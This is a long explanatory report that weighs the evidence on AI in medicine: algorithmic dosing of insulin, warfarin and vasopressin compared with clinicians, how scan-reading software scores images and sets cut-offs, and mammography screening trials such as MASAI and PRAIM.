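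Most trials of closed loops have used the same kind of comparator. In a 2025 trial, Kudva and colleagues assigned 319 adults with type 2 diabetes either to a closed-loop pump or to their existing way of taking insulin, and gave both groups glucose sensors. After 13 weeks, time in range had risen from 48% to 64% with the pump and from 51% to 52% without it. The pump can change the dose every few minutes, day and night, which neither a patient nor a doctor can do. The trial is good evidence for using the pump, but it didn't test whether a specialist with the same opportunities to adjust doses would have chosen worse ones.

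Averaging all these trials into one verdict on AI dosing would be a mistake. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, points out that "AI-assisted" covers everything from dose advice to neural networks that help to run a pump. The trials also differ in their patients, length and comparators.

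### Insulin: the system against usual hospital care

Hospitals usually compare a new dosing system with whatever their staff did before. At the University of California, San Francisco, physicians ordering insulin for patients who were fasting, fed through a tube, or fed through a vein could choose between the hospital's self-adjusting algorithm and conventional orders. According to Krigel, over three years of use, patients dosed by the algorithm had lower rates of severe high and low blood sugar and shorter hospital stays. Their physicians also wrote less than a twelfth as many insulin orders.

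The patients who were fasting or fed by vein received more insulin under the algorithm without more hypoglycaemia, so physicians may have been giving too little. This is plausible, since staff often raise doses slowly for fear of causing hypoglycaemia. But physicians decided which patients got the algorithm, and if they kept conventional orders for the most complicated cases, the algorithm would look better than it was. The team also kept adjusting the software during the three years, so the results don't come from a single fixed version.

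The largest analysis has a different weakness, which is that it compares the software with a protocol the hospitals used earlier. *Computerized intravenous insulin algorithm virtually eliminates severe hypoglycemia across 19 hospitals* (Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine, 2026) reports on 17,838 patients who received insulin by IV drip between 2023 and 2025. Software called Endotool IV set the drip rate using data from the patient's electronic record and an estimate of the insulin still in the body. Of 362,901 glucose readings, 16 were below 40 mg/dL. Under the earlier paper protocol, 0.23% of readings were that low, which would be about 835 readings out of the same total.

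The paper protocol was also an algorithm, although a simpler one that adjusted the drip mainly by how fast glucose was changing. The comparison is therefore between a newer set of rules and an older one, and we can learn little from it about expert judgement. The paper-protocol patients also came from an earlier period, and staffing, patients or other care may have changed since. Counting readings instead of patients can also mislead, because if the software prompts nurses to test more often, the share of very low readings can fall even if just as many patients have one.

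These problems probably don't explain the entire 98% reduction. The results were similar across the 19 hospitals, and patients with very poor kidney function, whose bodies clear insulin slowly, had about the same rate of severe lows as the others. The presenter's claim that the software also prevented 2,213 episodes of hypoglycaemia deserves less weight, because it counts the times the software predicted a low and recommended carbohydrate, and nobody can check how many of those lows would have happened.

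A randomised trial in intensive care shows how much the result can depend on what the algorithm is compared with. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (2017) compared nurses following a program called LOGIC-Insulin with nurses managing the insulin themselves at three centres. It measured glucose control with a penalty index that rises as glucose moves away from its target.

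| Centre | Mean glucose with software (mg/dL) | Mean glucose with nurses alone (mg/dL) | Reduction in penalty score with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven | 106 | 109 | 3.6 |
| Hasselt | 110 | 123 | 10.1 |
| Amsterdam | 134 | 150 | 15.1 |

The software helped least in Leuven, where the nurses already kept average glucose within target. It helped much more in the other two hospitals, where average glucose was too high when nurses chose the doses. A hospital would need to know how well its own nurses control glucose before it could use this trial to predict any benefit.

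Mild hypoglycaemia became more common with the software in Hasselt, although it became less common in Leuven. At all three centres, nurses using the software measured glucose more often, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra readings. Those readings take up nurses' time, so a hospital with too few nurses might not get the same result.

### Warfarin: three comparators, three answers

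Researchers have compared computer and human dosing of warfarin for much longer. The programs often do more than propose a dose. *Effects of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant therapy* describes CoaguTel, a Danish system from the early 2000s that also suggested when the patient should have the next blood test. The timing of the test matters because a slightly wrong dose does less harm if someone discovers it in a week instead of a month.

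The largest trial of such programs, which Poller and colleagues published in 2008, included 13,219 patients at 32 centres with an established interest in anticoagulation. Two commercial programs did at least as well as experienced staff. They kept patients' clotting results within target about one percentage point more of the time, though the overall reduction in bleeding, clots and other events was too small to rule out chance.

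Two 2013 trials of genetic dosing seemed to contradict each other. In the European trial, EU-PACT, patients whose starting dose was based partly on their genes spent 67.4% of the first 12 weeks within the target range, compared with 60.3% for patients given a standard starting dose. In the American trial, COAG, the figures over the first four weeks were 45.2% for patients dosed using genetic information and 45.4% for those dosed without it.

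Much of this disagreement is explained by what each trial compared genetic dosing with. COAG compared its genetic equation with an equation based on clinical facts such as age and body size. EU-PACT compared its own with a conventional loading schedule that took much less account of differences between patients. Genetic dosing may therefore be better than a fairly crude starting dose but no better than a good formula that uses no genetic information. Timing may also have mattered, because EU-PACT had the genetic result before the first dose, while many COAG patients started without it.

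The patients also differed. Nearly everyone in EU-PACT was white, while more than a quarter of the COAG patients were Black. Black patients in COAG spent less time within target with the genetic equation (35.2%) than with the clinical one (43.5%), a harm that an average over all the patients would have hidden. The genetic equation left out the CYP2C9 variants that are more common in people of African ancestry.

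### Sepsis: learned rules and a trial of fixed thresholds

For sepsis, most of the evidence compares a system's recommendations with what doctors did in the past. Doctors usually treat septic shock, a severe fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis, with norepinephrine first. They may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but guidelines don't specify exactly when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to look for a rule for when to add it.

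At each hour, the algorithm chose whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, organ function and lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood during shock. The researchers developed the algorithm on records from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on records from 10,217 patients elsewhere.

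The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of those patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting sooner, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for the doctors. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule's recommendations.

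This doesn't show that the rule would save lives. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who start vasopressin early may also watch their patients more closely. They calculated that an unmeasured factor could fully explain the result if it made both following the rule and dying about 46% more likely, which seems possible in intensive care. The records also contained few exact examples of the rule in use. Among patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who received it, only 14% started in the recommended hour.

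The link with survival also depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when they grouped the data into two-hour periods instead of one-hour periods, or when they gave every part of the reward equal weight. Neither choice has anything to do with the patients' biology, so a rule that doctors could rely on should hold under both.

Earlier trials of vasopressin also gave little reason to expect such a large benefit. *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 guide to reading AI studies, notes that in pooled trials the risk of death with this type of drug was 0.95 times the risk without it. The uncertainty range was 0.87 to 1.04, so there may be no benefit. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care specialist quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, also disagreed that the study showed reinforcement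 learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

A large trial has since tested earlier vasopressin, but without the learned rule. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports on 3,959 patients in a trial that assigned strategies to whole hospitals. The early strategy recommended vasopressin once other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the late strategy recommended it at 0.4. Within 28 days, 31.8% of patients died under the early strategy and 33.0% under the late one, a difference too small to show a benefit.

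This makes the 19% figure harder to believe, but doesn't refute it. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, clinicians could start at another dose or not give the drug at all. Among the patients whose treatment the two strategies were most likely to change, 68.0% received vasopressin under the early strategy and 42.7% under the late one. With so small a difference in treatment, a modest benefit could go undetected. The learned rule also uses time since the start of shock, organ function and lactate, so it might identify patients who benefit from an early start even if a fixed threshold can't. Researchers would have to test the rule itself to find out.

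Researchers are closer to doing this than they were, but not very close. The AI Clinician has moved from old records to live ones. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a study in which the system runs in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units. In the preceding study, off-duty doctors reviewed its recommendations on batches of patient data. Imperial College London's protocol for the new study, *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, says it is observational and aims to confirm that the software is robust and reliable. A good result would show that the software works on the ward, but not whether its doses are any better than the doctors'.

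A pilot trial at the Cleveland Clinic uses the hospital's record software to assign patients to early or usual vasopressin. According to DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the trial was recruiting 300 patients in March 2026, mainly to test whether this method can produce two groups with clearly different treatment times. That would help prepare for a test of a learned rule, since the 2026 trial had trouble keeping its two strategies distinct.

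### When sensors, pumps and calculators fail

Dosing trials mostly test whether the algorithm picks good doses. In everyday use, patients can also be harmed when a sensor misreads, a battery runs flat or a screen omits part of a number. Three recent recalls and corrections in diabetes care each involved a different component.

In November 2025, Abbott warned that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give falsely low readings for long periods, and traced the fault to one production line. About three million sensors in the United States were affected. Abbott had received 736 reports worldwide of serious harm, and seven of deaths, that might be connected with the fault. A person who trusts a falsely low reading may eat unneeded sugar or skip a needed insulin dose. If the sensor controls a pump, the pump may cut the insulin automatically. A finger-prick test could reveal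 the fault, but people would need some reason to doubt the sensor before doing one.

In the second case, the insulin calculation was sound but the pump could lose power. A version of Tandem's t:connect phone app, whose recall the FDA classed as serious in 2024, could crash and restart repeatedly. The constant communication with the pump drained the pump's battery, and insulin delivery stopped when the battery ran out. By April 2024, Tandem had received 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths. A wearer who noticed the battery falling faster than usual could charge it, but one who was asleep would depend on the pump's alarm to wake them.

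The third involved the dose calculator in the Omnipod 5 app for Android phones. In late 2023, Insulet warned users that the calculator could drop the decimal point if it was the first character they typed when changing a dose. Someone who entered ".5" could get 5 units, ten times the intended amount. The error was visible on the screen, so a wearer who reread the number before confirming might well have caught it. But people enter doses several times a day, often just before eating, and are unlikely to check every one.

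We can't estimate from these reports how often such devices cause harm, because a report may describe an injury that the device didn't cause, and many real injuries probably go unreported. The reports do show that a system can fail its user even if its formula chooses doses as well as a specialist does. They also show that some failures are easier to notice than others, depending on where they occur. Anyone who looks at the screen can see a typing error, but a faulty sensor's readings can look normal until someone takes a second measurement.

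### Better, equal or unknown

| Compared with | Insulin | Warfarin | Vasopressin in septic shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists or experienced staff | Not worse, in short or closely supervised use | Slightly better time within target | No trial of a learned rule |
| Usual care or simpler rules | Often better, by an amount that depends on local care | Genetic dosing beat a standard starting dose but not a clinical formula | Better only in an analysis of old records |
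| Patients managing alone | Better in several trials | Not tested in the trials above | Does not apply |

In the direct comparisons here, algorithms beat experts only for warfarin, and only by a small margin. For insulin, the comparisons with specialists support equivalence at most, although that would already be valuable on a ward with no specialist. Nobody has shown that learned sepsis dosing is better than clinicians' dosing or equivalent to it. Most of the favourable results are for glucose levels or clotting tests, and only much larger and longer trials could show whether patients have fewer strokes, bleeds or deaths.

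## How does software flag an abnormality on a scan?

Most scan-reading software gives each scan a score and flags the scan if the score passes a cut-off. When the software misses a disease, the score may have been wrong, or someone may have set the wrong cut-off. These errors have different causes, and often different people could have prevented them.

### From scan to flag

Lunit INSIGHT MMG, a South Korean program, looks for cancer on mammograms. Its developers trained it on more than 200,000 mammography cases from Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom, according to *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* (Han, Yun and colleagues, 2025).

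To train the software, developers need scans labelled with whether the patient had the disease, usually based on a biopsy or later follow-up, and often with where it was on the image. The choice of label affects what the software will find. Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that a label based on cancer seen under the microscope may include cancers that would never have harmed the patient.

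The program is a neural network, a long chain of calculations with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Early calculations respond to simple patterns such as edges and bright specks, and later ones combine these into larger shapes. During training, the network scores a scan, and the computer compares the score with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, tissue that resembles the labelled cancers tends to get a high score. People cannot easily extract a rule such as "look for masses with spiky edges" from the finished weights.

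Suppose the trained network scores three regions of a new mammogram at 8, 12 and 71 out of 100. A simple way to score the whole examination is to take the highest score, 71. If the cut-off is 35, the software flags the examination and marks the third region.

A score of 71 doesn't mean a 71% chance of cancer. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran another commercial program, ProFound AI, on 22,673 Swiss screening mammograms. Fewer than 3% of the mammograms that scored 23 or more out of 100 were from women with cancer.

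### Known diseases and departures from normal

Lunit's program looks for a disease that was present in its training scans. An anomaly detector, in the strict sense, is trained only on healthy scans and flags whatever differs from them, though people sometimes use "anomaly detection" for both methods.

Most such detectors compress a new scan into a short description, then rebuild the image from that description. Because the network was trained only on healthy scans, it should rebuild a tumour as something closer to healthy tissue. The software compares the original with the rebuilt version and marks where they differ. *Panda* (2026), a research model for pelvic MRI, makes a similar comparison inside the network. It gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1 and uses the highest as the score for the image. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance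 imaging anomalies* (2026) describes a detector for radiotherapy that flags an image only if two separate measures depart from normal, which should reduce false flags.

In principle, this method could find a disease that nobody thought to include in the training data. In practice, it is still much less accurate. Mahé, Bannier and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging*, reviewed 33 studies, most of them on brain MRI. Many of these studies used the Dice score, which measures how well the area the software marks overlaps with the area an expert marks:

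Dice = 2 × shared area ÷ (software's area + expert's area)

If the software and an expert each mark 100 pixels as abnormal and 50 of them overlap, the Dice score, which measures their agreement, is 0.5. For brain tumours, anomaly detectors scored between 0.30 and 0.77 when researchers hadn't picked the cut-off to suit the test data. Models trained on labelled tumours now regularly score above 0.90. For multiple sclerosis, which leaves small, scattered lesions, several studies of anomaly detectors reported scores below 0.30.

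A powerful network may rebuild the tumour so faithfully that no difference is left to mark. If developers restrict the network to prevent this, it may also alter healthy tissue in the rebuilt image and raise false flags. The healthy training set also has to be very clean. Mahé and colleagues cite evidence that performance can drop significantly even if just 3% of its scans contain disease.

Most detectors in routine clinical use, such as Lunit's program and Annalise Enterprise, are trained on known diseases. Anomaly detection is still largely a research method, and 18 of the 33 studies used only data from a single centre or the researchers' own institution.

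### Choosing the cut-off

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) simulates a policy in which radiologists read only the mammograms that score above a cut-off. It uses 114,229 past mammograms, 864 of them from women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year, all scored by a program called Mirai. Mirai estimates a woman's risk of cancer instead of marking a lesion, but a cut-off works the same way.

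| Cut-off | Cancers sent to a radiologist | Cancers set aside unread | Healthy scans sent to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 641 | 223 | 28,368 |
| 0.05 | 815 | 49 | 72,287 |

The lower cut-off sends radiologists 174 more scans with cancer and 43,919 more healthy scans, or about 250 healthy scans for each extra cancer. Each of these false alarms means only that a radiologist has to read the scan. If every flag led to a recall, the burden would be much greater, because each woman flagged would have to come back for more tests.

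Radiologists had also missed some of the cancers that the software would have set aside. At the lower cut-off, they had caught 30 of the 49. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that this policy would spare radiologists 36% of their reading. They also estimate that it would not increase missed cancers overall, assuming that radiologists with fewer scans to read would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed among the remaining scans. They chose the 30% figure only as an illustration. At 10%, the policy would miss about 17 more cancers than ordinary reading.

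The higher cut-off came from a standard formula, the Youden index, which selects the point where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. Using it involves a value judgement, because it gives a percentage point of each equal weight. In these data, one point of sensitivity is about 9 cancers, and one point of specificity is about 1,134 healthy scans. The formula therefore gives one missed cancer about the same weight as 131 healthy scans read unnecessarily. If cancer were twice as common, the figure would be about 65, although missing a cancer would be just as serious for the patient.

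Manufacturers may adjust their recommended cut-off for each hospital. In the British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 past cases from each of two centres to find the cut-off that best suited the local recall rate. Hospitals can also influence the choice, but the radiologist reading a particular scan normally can't.

Whoever sets the cut-off settles in advance roughly how many cancers will go unflagged. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* compared two cut-offs for one program. At the developer's recommended cut-off, the program caught cancer in 282 of 318 affected breasts. At a lower one, where its specificity matched that of human readers, it caught 293. The program had missed the additional 11 without any malfunction, because their scores fell between the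 two cut-offs. Whether it flagged them depended on which cut-off someone had chosen before the women were screened.

### Where the software fits into the workflow

A detector can affect a radiologist very differently depending on when its output appears. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a British test of Google's mammography system in which the result was typically ready 18 minutes after the scan, while the first human reading took place about two days later. A hospital can therefore show radiologists the output before, during or after their own reading, or not at all.

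The most modest use is to sort the queue of scans waiting to be read. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) describes a study in which the software Mirai flagged 525 of 4,145 mammograms as high-risk, and staff offered the women concerned an immediate reading. This kind of software reorders the radiologists' list or adds a priority label before they open a scan, but they still read every scan.

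Software can also work alongside the radiologist. In two of the studies covered by the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, radiologists could call up scores and heatmaps during an ordinary reading. The heatmaps colour the areas the software marks as suspicious. Other programs outline the lesion and put a score beside it, as in an example in *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's guidance. The radiologist may then see the software's result before reaching a conclusion.

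European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, which is called double reading. If software replaces the second reader, the remaining radiologist can read without seeing its output, and another specialist settles any disagreement. Kelly and colleagues estimated that this would cut ordinary human readings by 46%, but that settling disagreements would take 60% more readings. Some studies left out the specialist and recalled a woman if either the radiologist or the software flagged her scan.

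Hospitals can also keep both radiologists and add the software as an extra reader. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which the ordinary readers never saw the software's results. If they decided against recall but the software had flagged the scan, a panel of senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions marked. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which readers saw the software's results only at a consensus meeting after the first readings.

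A larger change is letting the score determine how many people read the scan. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists before anyone had looked at it. Scans with low scores went to one radiologist instead of two. The software also highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists.

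Finally, software can clear normal scans without a radiologist seeing them, unless another clinician asks for a review. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oxipit obtained the first European certification for this use on chest X-rays, though UK rules still require a human to sign off each report. With cut-offs set to catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays, the systems in the studies it cites could clear 28% to 67% of the normal ones.

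Those figures also depend on what "normal" means. Developers might disagree about whether harmless, long-standing changes in an elderly patient's lungs count as normal. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan even if everyone calls the X-ray normal. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays, since otherwise nobody would routinely check them for errors.

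### Why detectors fail

A network may learn a shortcut, a pattern that appears alongside the disease in the training scans but has nothing to do with it. For example, if most of the cancer scans came from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another, the network could do well by recognising each hospital's scanner. It would also do well in testing, as long as the test scans came from the same two hospitals.

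Li and Wang discuss a study that was open to this problem, in which Agyekum and colleagues trained a model to predict from ultrasound images whether a thyroid cancer had a particular mutation. It scored 0.98 on 42 test patients, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. But the researchers had pooled patients from two institutions before dividing them into training and test groups, so the result can't show whether the model would work elsewhere. The pooling doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, but a test at a hospital that had supplied no training scans would be much more informative.

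New equipment can cause errors even if the network has learned the right patterns. Blum and colleagues compared ProFound AI's scores on mammograms from three machines. After they adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women, scores from the Philips machine were about 10 points lower than those from the Siemens and GE machines. With the same cut-off of 23 for all three machines, the software missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips scans, compared with 2 of 62 on Siemens scans.

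The best cut-offs for the three machines were 16 for Philips, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens. Even at a cut-off of 16, the software still missed 8 of the 33 cancers scanned on Philips machines. The researchers chose and tested the cut-offs on the same scans, so the software could do worse on new ones. It was licensed for all three machines, and at first neither the screening programme nor its radiologists knew that the scores differed. A radiologist who had learned to ignore a score of 20 on a GE or Siemens machine could easily have ignored a cancer with that score on a Philips machine.

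Kelly and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran Google's system at two London screening services in 2023, without letting it affect patients' care. They had set the cut-offs using scans from 2016. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The old cut-offs no longer suited the new scans, although the system still ranked scans as well as before. After about two weeks the team raised the cut-offs, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. This error was fairly easy to notice because recall rates are available quickly. If the cut-offs had been too high, the missed cancers might have taken months or years to appear.

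Detectors can also fail on diseases that were rare or absent in training. Mahé and colleagues explain that models trained on labelled disease generally rely on new patients having the same kinds of abnormality as the patients in the training data. Anomaly detectors are meant to avoid this weakness, but the review cites NOVA, a test set of rare brain conditions, as evidence that rare conditions are difficult for them too.

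The software may also struggle with more ordinary findings. Han and colleagues looked at 41 breast lesions that radiologists considered moderately or highly suspicious but that Lunit's program scored below 35. Most of them contained tiny calcium deposits. Eight were cancers, with an average score of 13.4, compared with 10.9 for the harmless ones. That difference could be due to chance, so a low score was little help in deciding which of these women had cancer. The study doesn't establish whether gaps in the training data caused the problem.

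Marks and heatmaps show where the software responded but not why. A hot spot over a tumour could reflect the tumour's shape or an unrelated feature in the same place. Sometimes the location is also wrong. Kelly and colleagues tested the system on earlier mammograms from women whose cancer was diagnosed after a normal screen and before the next one was due. It flagged a quarter of these women, but it marked the exact lesion in only 58% of the cases it flagged, and in 12% it did not mark the correct breast. A radiologist who examined only the marked area could find nothing wrong there and dismiss a correct warning.

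## Does AI find more disease on scans than radiologists do?

In breast screening, radiologists who use AI have found more cancers than radiologists who don't, both in a large randomised trial and in a larger observational study. A person still read every scan in both studies, so neither shows that AI by itself finds more than radiologists do. The evidence on software working alone is more mixed, and nobody knows yet whether finding the extra cancers reduces deaths.

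### The MASAI trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to either AI-supported mammogram reading or ordinary double reading without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program called Transpara scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

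The radiologists could see the score in their list of scans, and the trial's designers wanted it to influence them. A radiologist who knows that cancer is rare among low-scoring scans should raise fewer false alarms on them and look harder at the high-scoring ones. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists had instructions to switch on these marks only after reading the scan themselves.

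In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, meaning cancers found after a normal screen and before the next one, or within two years. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the number of women behind each rate.

| | With AI (one or two radiologists) | Without AI (two radiologists) |
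|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval: 9% to 51%), and radiologists did 44% less reading. False alarms hardly changed. These results are impressive together because a screening programme can usually find more cancers only by recalling more healthy women or paying for more readings.

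The radiologists contributed a lot to this result. They had instructions to recall every woman whose scan scored in roughly the top 1%, except for obvious false alarms, and they recalled only 38.9% of these women. If the software had decided, about 400 more women would have come back for tests than the 1,110 who did. Gommers said in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI".

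MASAI also tested the scores and marks as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed to the gain. The radiologists may have needed time to learn how to use them. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 critical review, the detection rates among the first 80,033 women were 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The final totals imply rates of roughly 7 with AI and 4.5 without among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the software and came to trust it more. Chance could also explain much of the change, since only about 150 of the cancers were in this last group.

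### The "12% reduction" in interval cancers

The trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although many news reports said it had cut them by 12%. The AI group did have about 12% fewer, but that is a difference of 11 women out of more than 100,000, and the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

The researchers set out to show non-inferiority, defined as an increase in interval cancers of less than 20%, and the upper end of the estimated range, 18%, was just within that limit. The trial therefore shows that screening can usually drop the second radiologist, if the first has this software, without missing many more cancers. This is valuable where radiologists are scarce. But a trial would need well over half a million women in each group to have a good chance of confirming a 12% reduction from such a low starting rate.

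Some experts also overstate what the figure shows. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), called the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement, but the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* labels it non-significant.

The same problem affects the claim that AI led to fewer aggressive cancers between screens. The AI group had 38 interval cancers larger than 2 cm, compared with 48 in the other group, and 43 of the types that tend to have a worse outlook, compared with 59. Both differences favour AI, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as a description of what happened.

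It is also unclear how well the results would apply in other countries. MASAI used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs an Indian radiology AI company, told Telegraph India that India has no organised national screening and that image quality varies greatly between hospitals. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but his caution seems right, given how much one program's scores can differ between machines.

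### PRAIM and its safety net

The German PRAIM study included a much wider range of equipment and staff. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. Two radiologists read every scan, and at least one used the AI for 260,739 of the women.

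The software, Vara MG, tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and provided what its makers call a safety net for the most suspicious ones. The safety net showed nothing while the radiologist read the scan, but if the radiologist then called a highly suspicious scan normal, it displayed an alert with the suspicious area marked. The radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion.

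Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts also marked cancers.

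Comparing the AI group with the rest is harder, because PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the AI to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because their usual software had better tools for examining suspicious scans. The AI group therefore included more than its share of easy, healthy scans.

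The researchers had to change their analysis plan to deal with this. They compared scans with the same tag and the same pair of readers, and gave the most weight to those that could as easily have been read either way. The adjustment made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw count | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, raw count | 44.5 | 38.4 |
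| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI after adjustment (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), but only about 8% higher in the raw counts. The finding that AI didn't increase recalls depends entirely on the adjustment, because the raw recall rate was clearly higher in the AI group. The team tested its method on a comparison where AI should have made no difference and found a reassuringly small difference of 0.8%. But the uncertainty around that figure was about 10 percentage points in each direction, so the test could have missed a moderate bias. At least one author was employed by the company that makes Vara MG.

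PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence than MASAI for the size of the benefit. Its most convincing result is arguably the 204 cancers found through the safety net, because that count doesn't depend on comparing the two groups.

### Studies that found no gain

Many studies have found no increase in detection. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screens and compared AI-supported reading with ordinary double reading. The detection rate with AI was 1.01 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). Recalls didn't change either.

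This contradicts MASAI less than it may seem. Many of the pooled studies, which were published up to 2024, used AI to replace a radiologist, and finding the same number of cancers with half the readers is a kind of success. Still, the pooled results show that adding AI to a screening programme doesn't necessarily find more cancer.

Screening can find slightly less disease when AI replaces a radiologist. RSNA's *AI as a second reader in mammography* describes a Danish study that used more than 249,000 past mammograms to estimate what would have happened if AI had replaced one of the two radiologists. Replacing the first reader maintained detection. Replacing the second cut the workload by almost half and slightly reduced recalls, but sensitivity fell by 1.5%. That loss is small, but a national programme that accepted it would miss some cancers it now finds.

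Radiologists sometimes reject cancers that the software has found. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested AI in place of the second reader on 50,000 past British cases, with radiologists settling the disagreements. The result was non-inferior to two human readers. The radiologists correctly dismissed many of the software's false alarms, but they also dismissed its findings for some women whose cancer appeared before or at the next screen.

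### Software against one radiologist

A few studies compare the software with a person. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system on 115,973 past British mammograms and compared it with the first radiologist to read each one. The system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, versus 43.7% for the radiologist, and a slightly lower specificity (94.3% versus 95.2%). Both sensitivities are low compared with MASAI's because the study followed the women for 39 months, so it also counted cancers that may have been invisible or absent at the time of the scan.

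On this evidence, the software found more cancer than one radiologist working alone. But British screening uses two readers, who can discuss a difficult case, and the software may not do better than the two of them together.

The result also depends on how researchers measure radiologists' performance. *ESR Essentials* cites a review in which AI did better than radiologists in reader studies, where radiologists read a set of scans selected for research. AI scored 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in actual screening, the two performed about equally well. Radiologists may read differently when no patient depends on the answer, and research sets usually contain far more cancers than a normal day's screening.

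Average scores also hide large differences between programmes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, puts the average for AI alone at about 0.89 on the same scale, but estimates that a new study could plausibly find anything from 0.73, too inaccurate to be much use, to 0.96, which would be excellent. A hospital can't know where in that range the software would score without testing it on its own scans.

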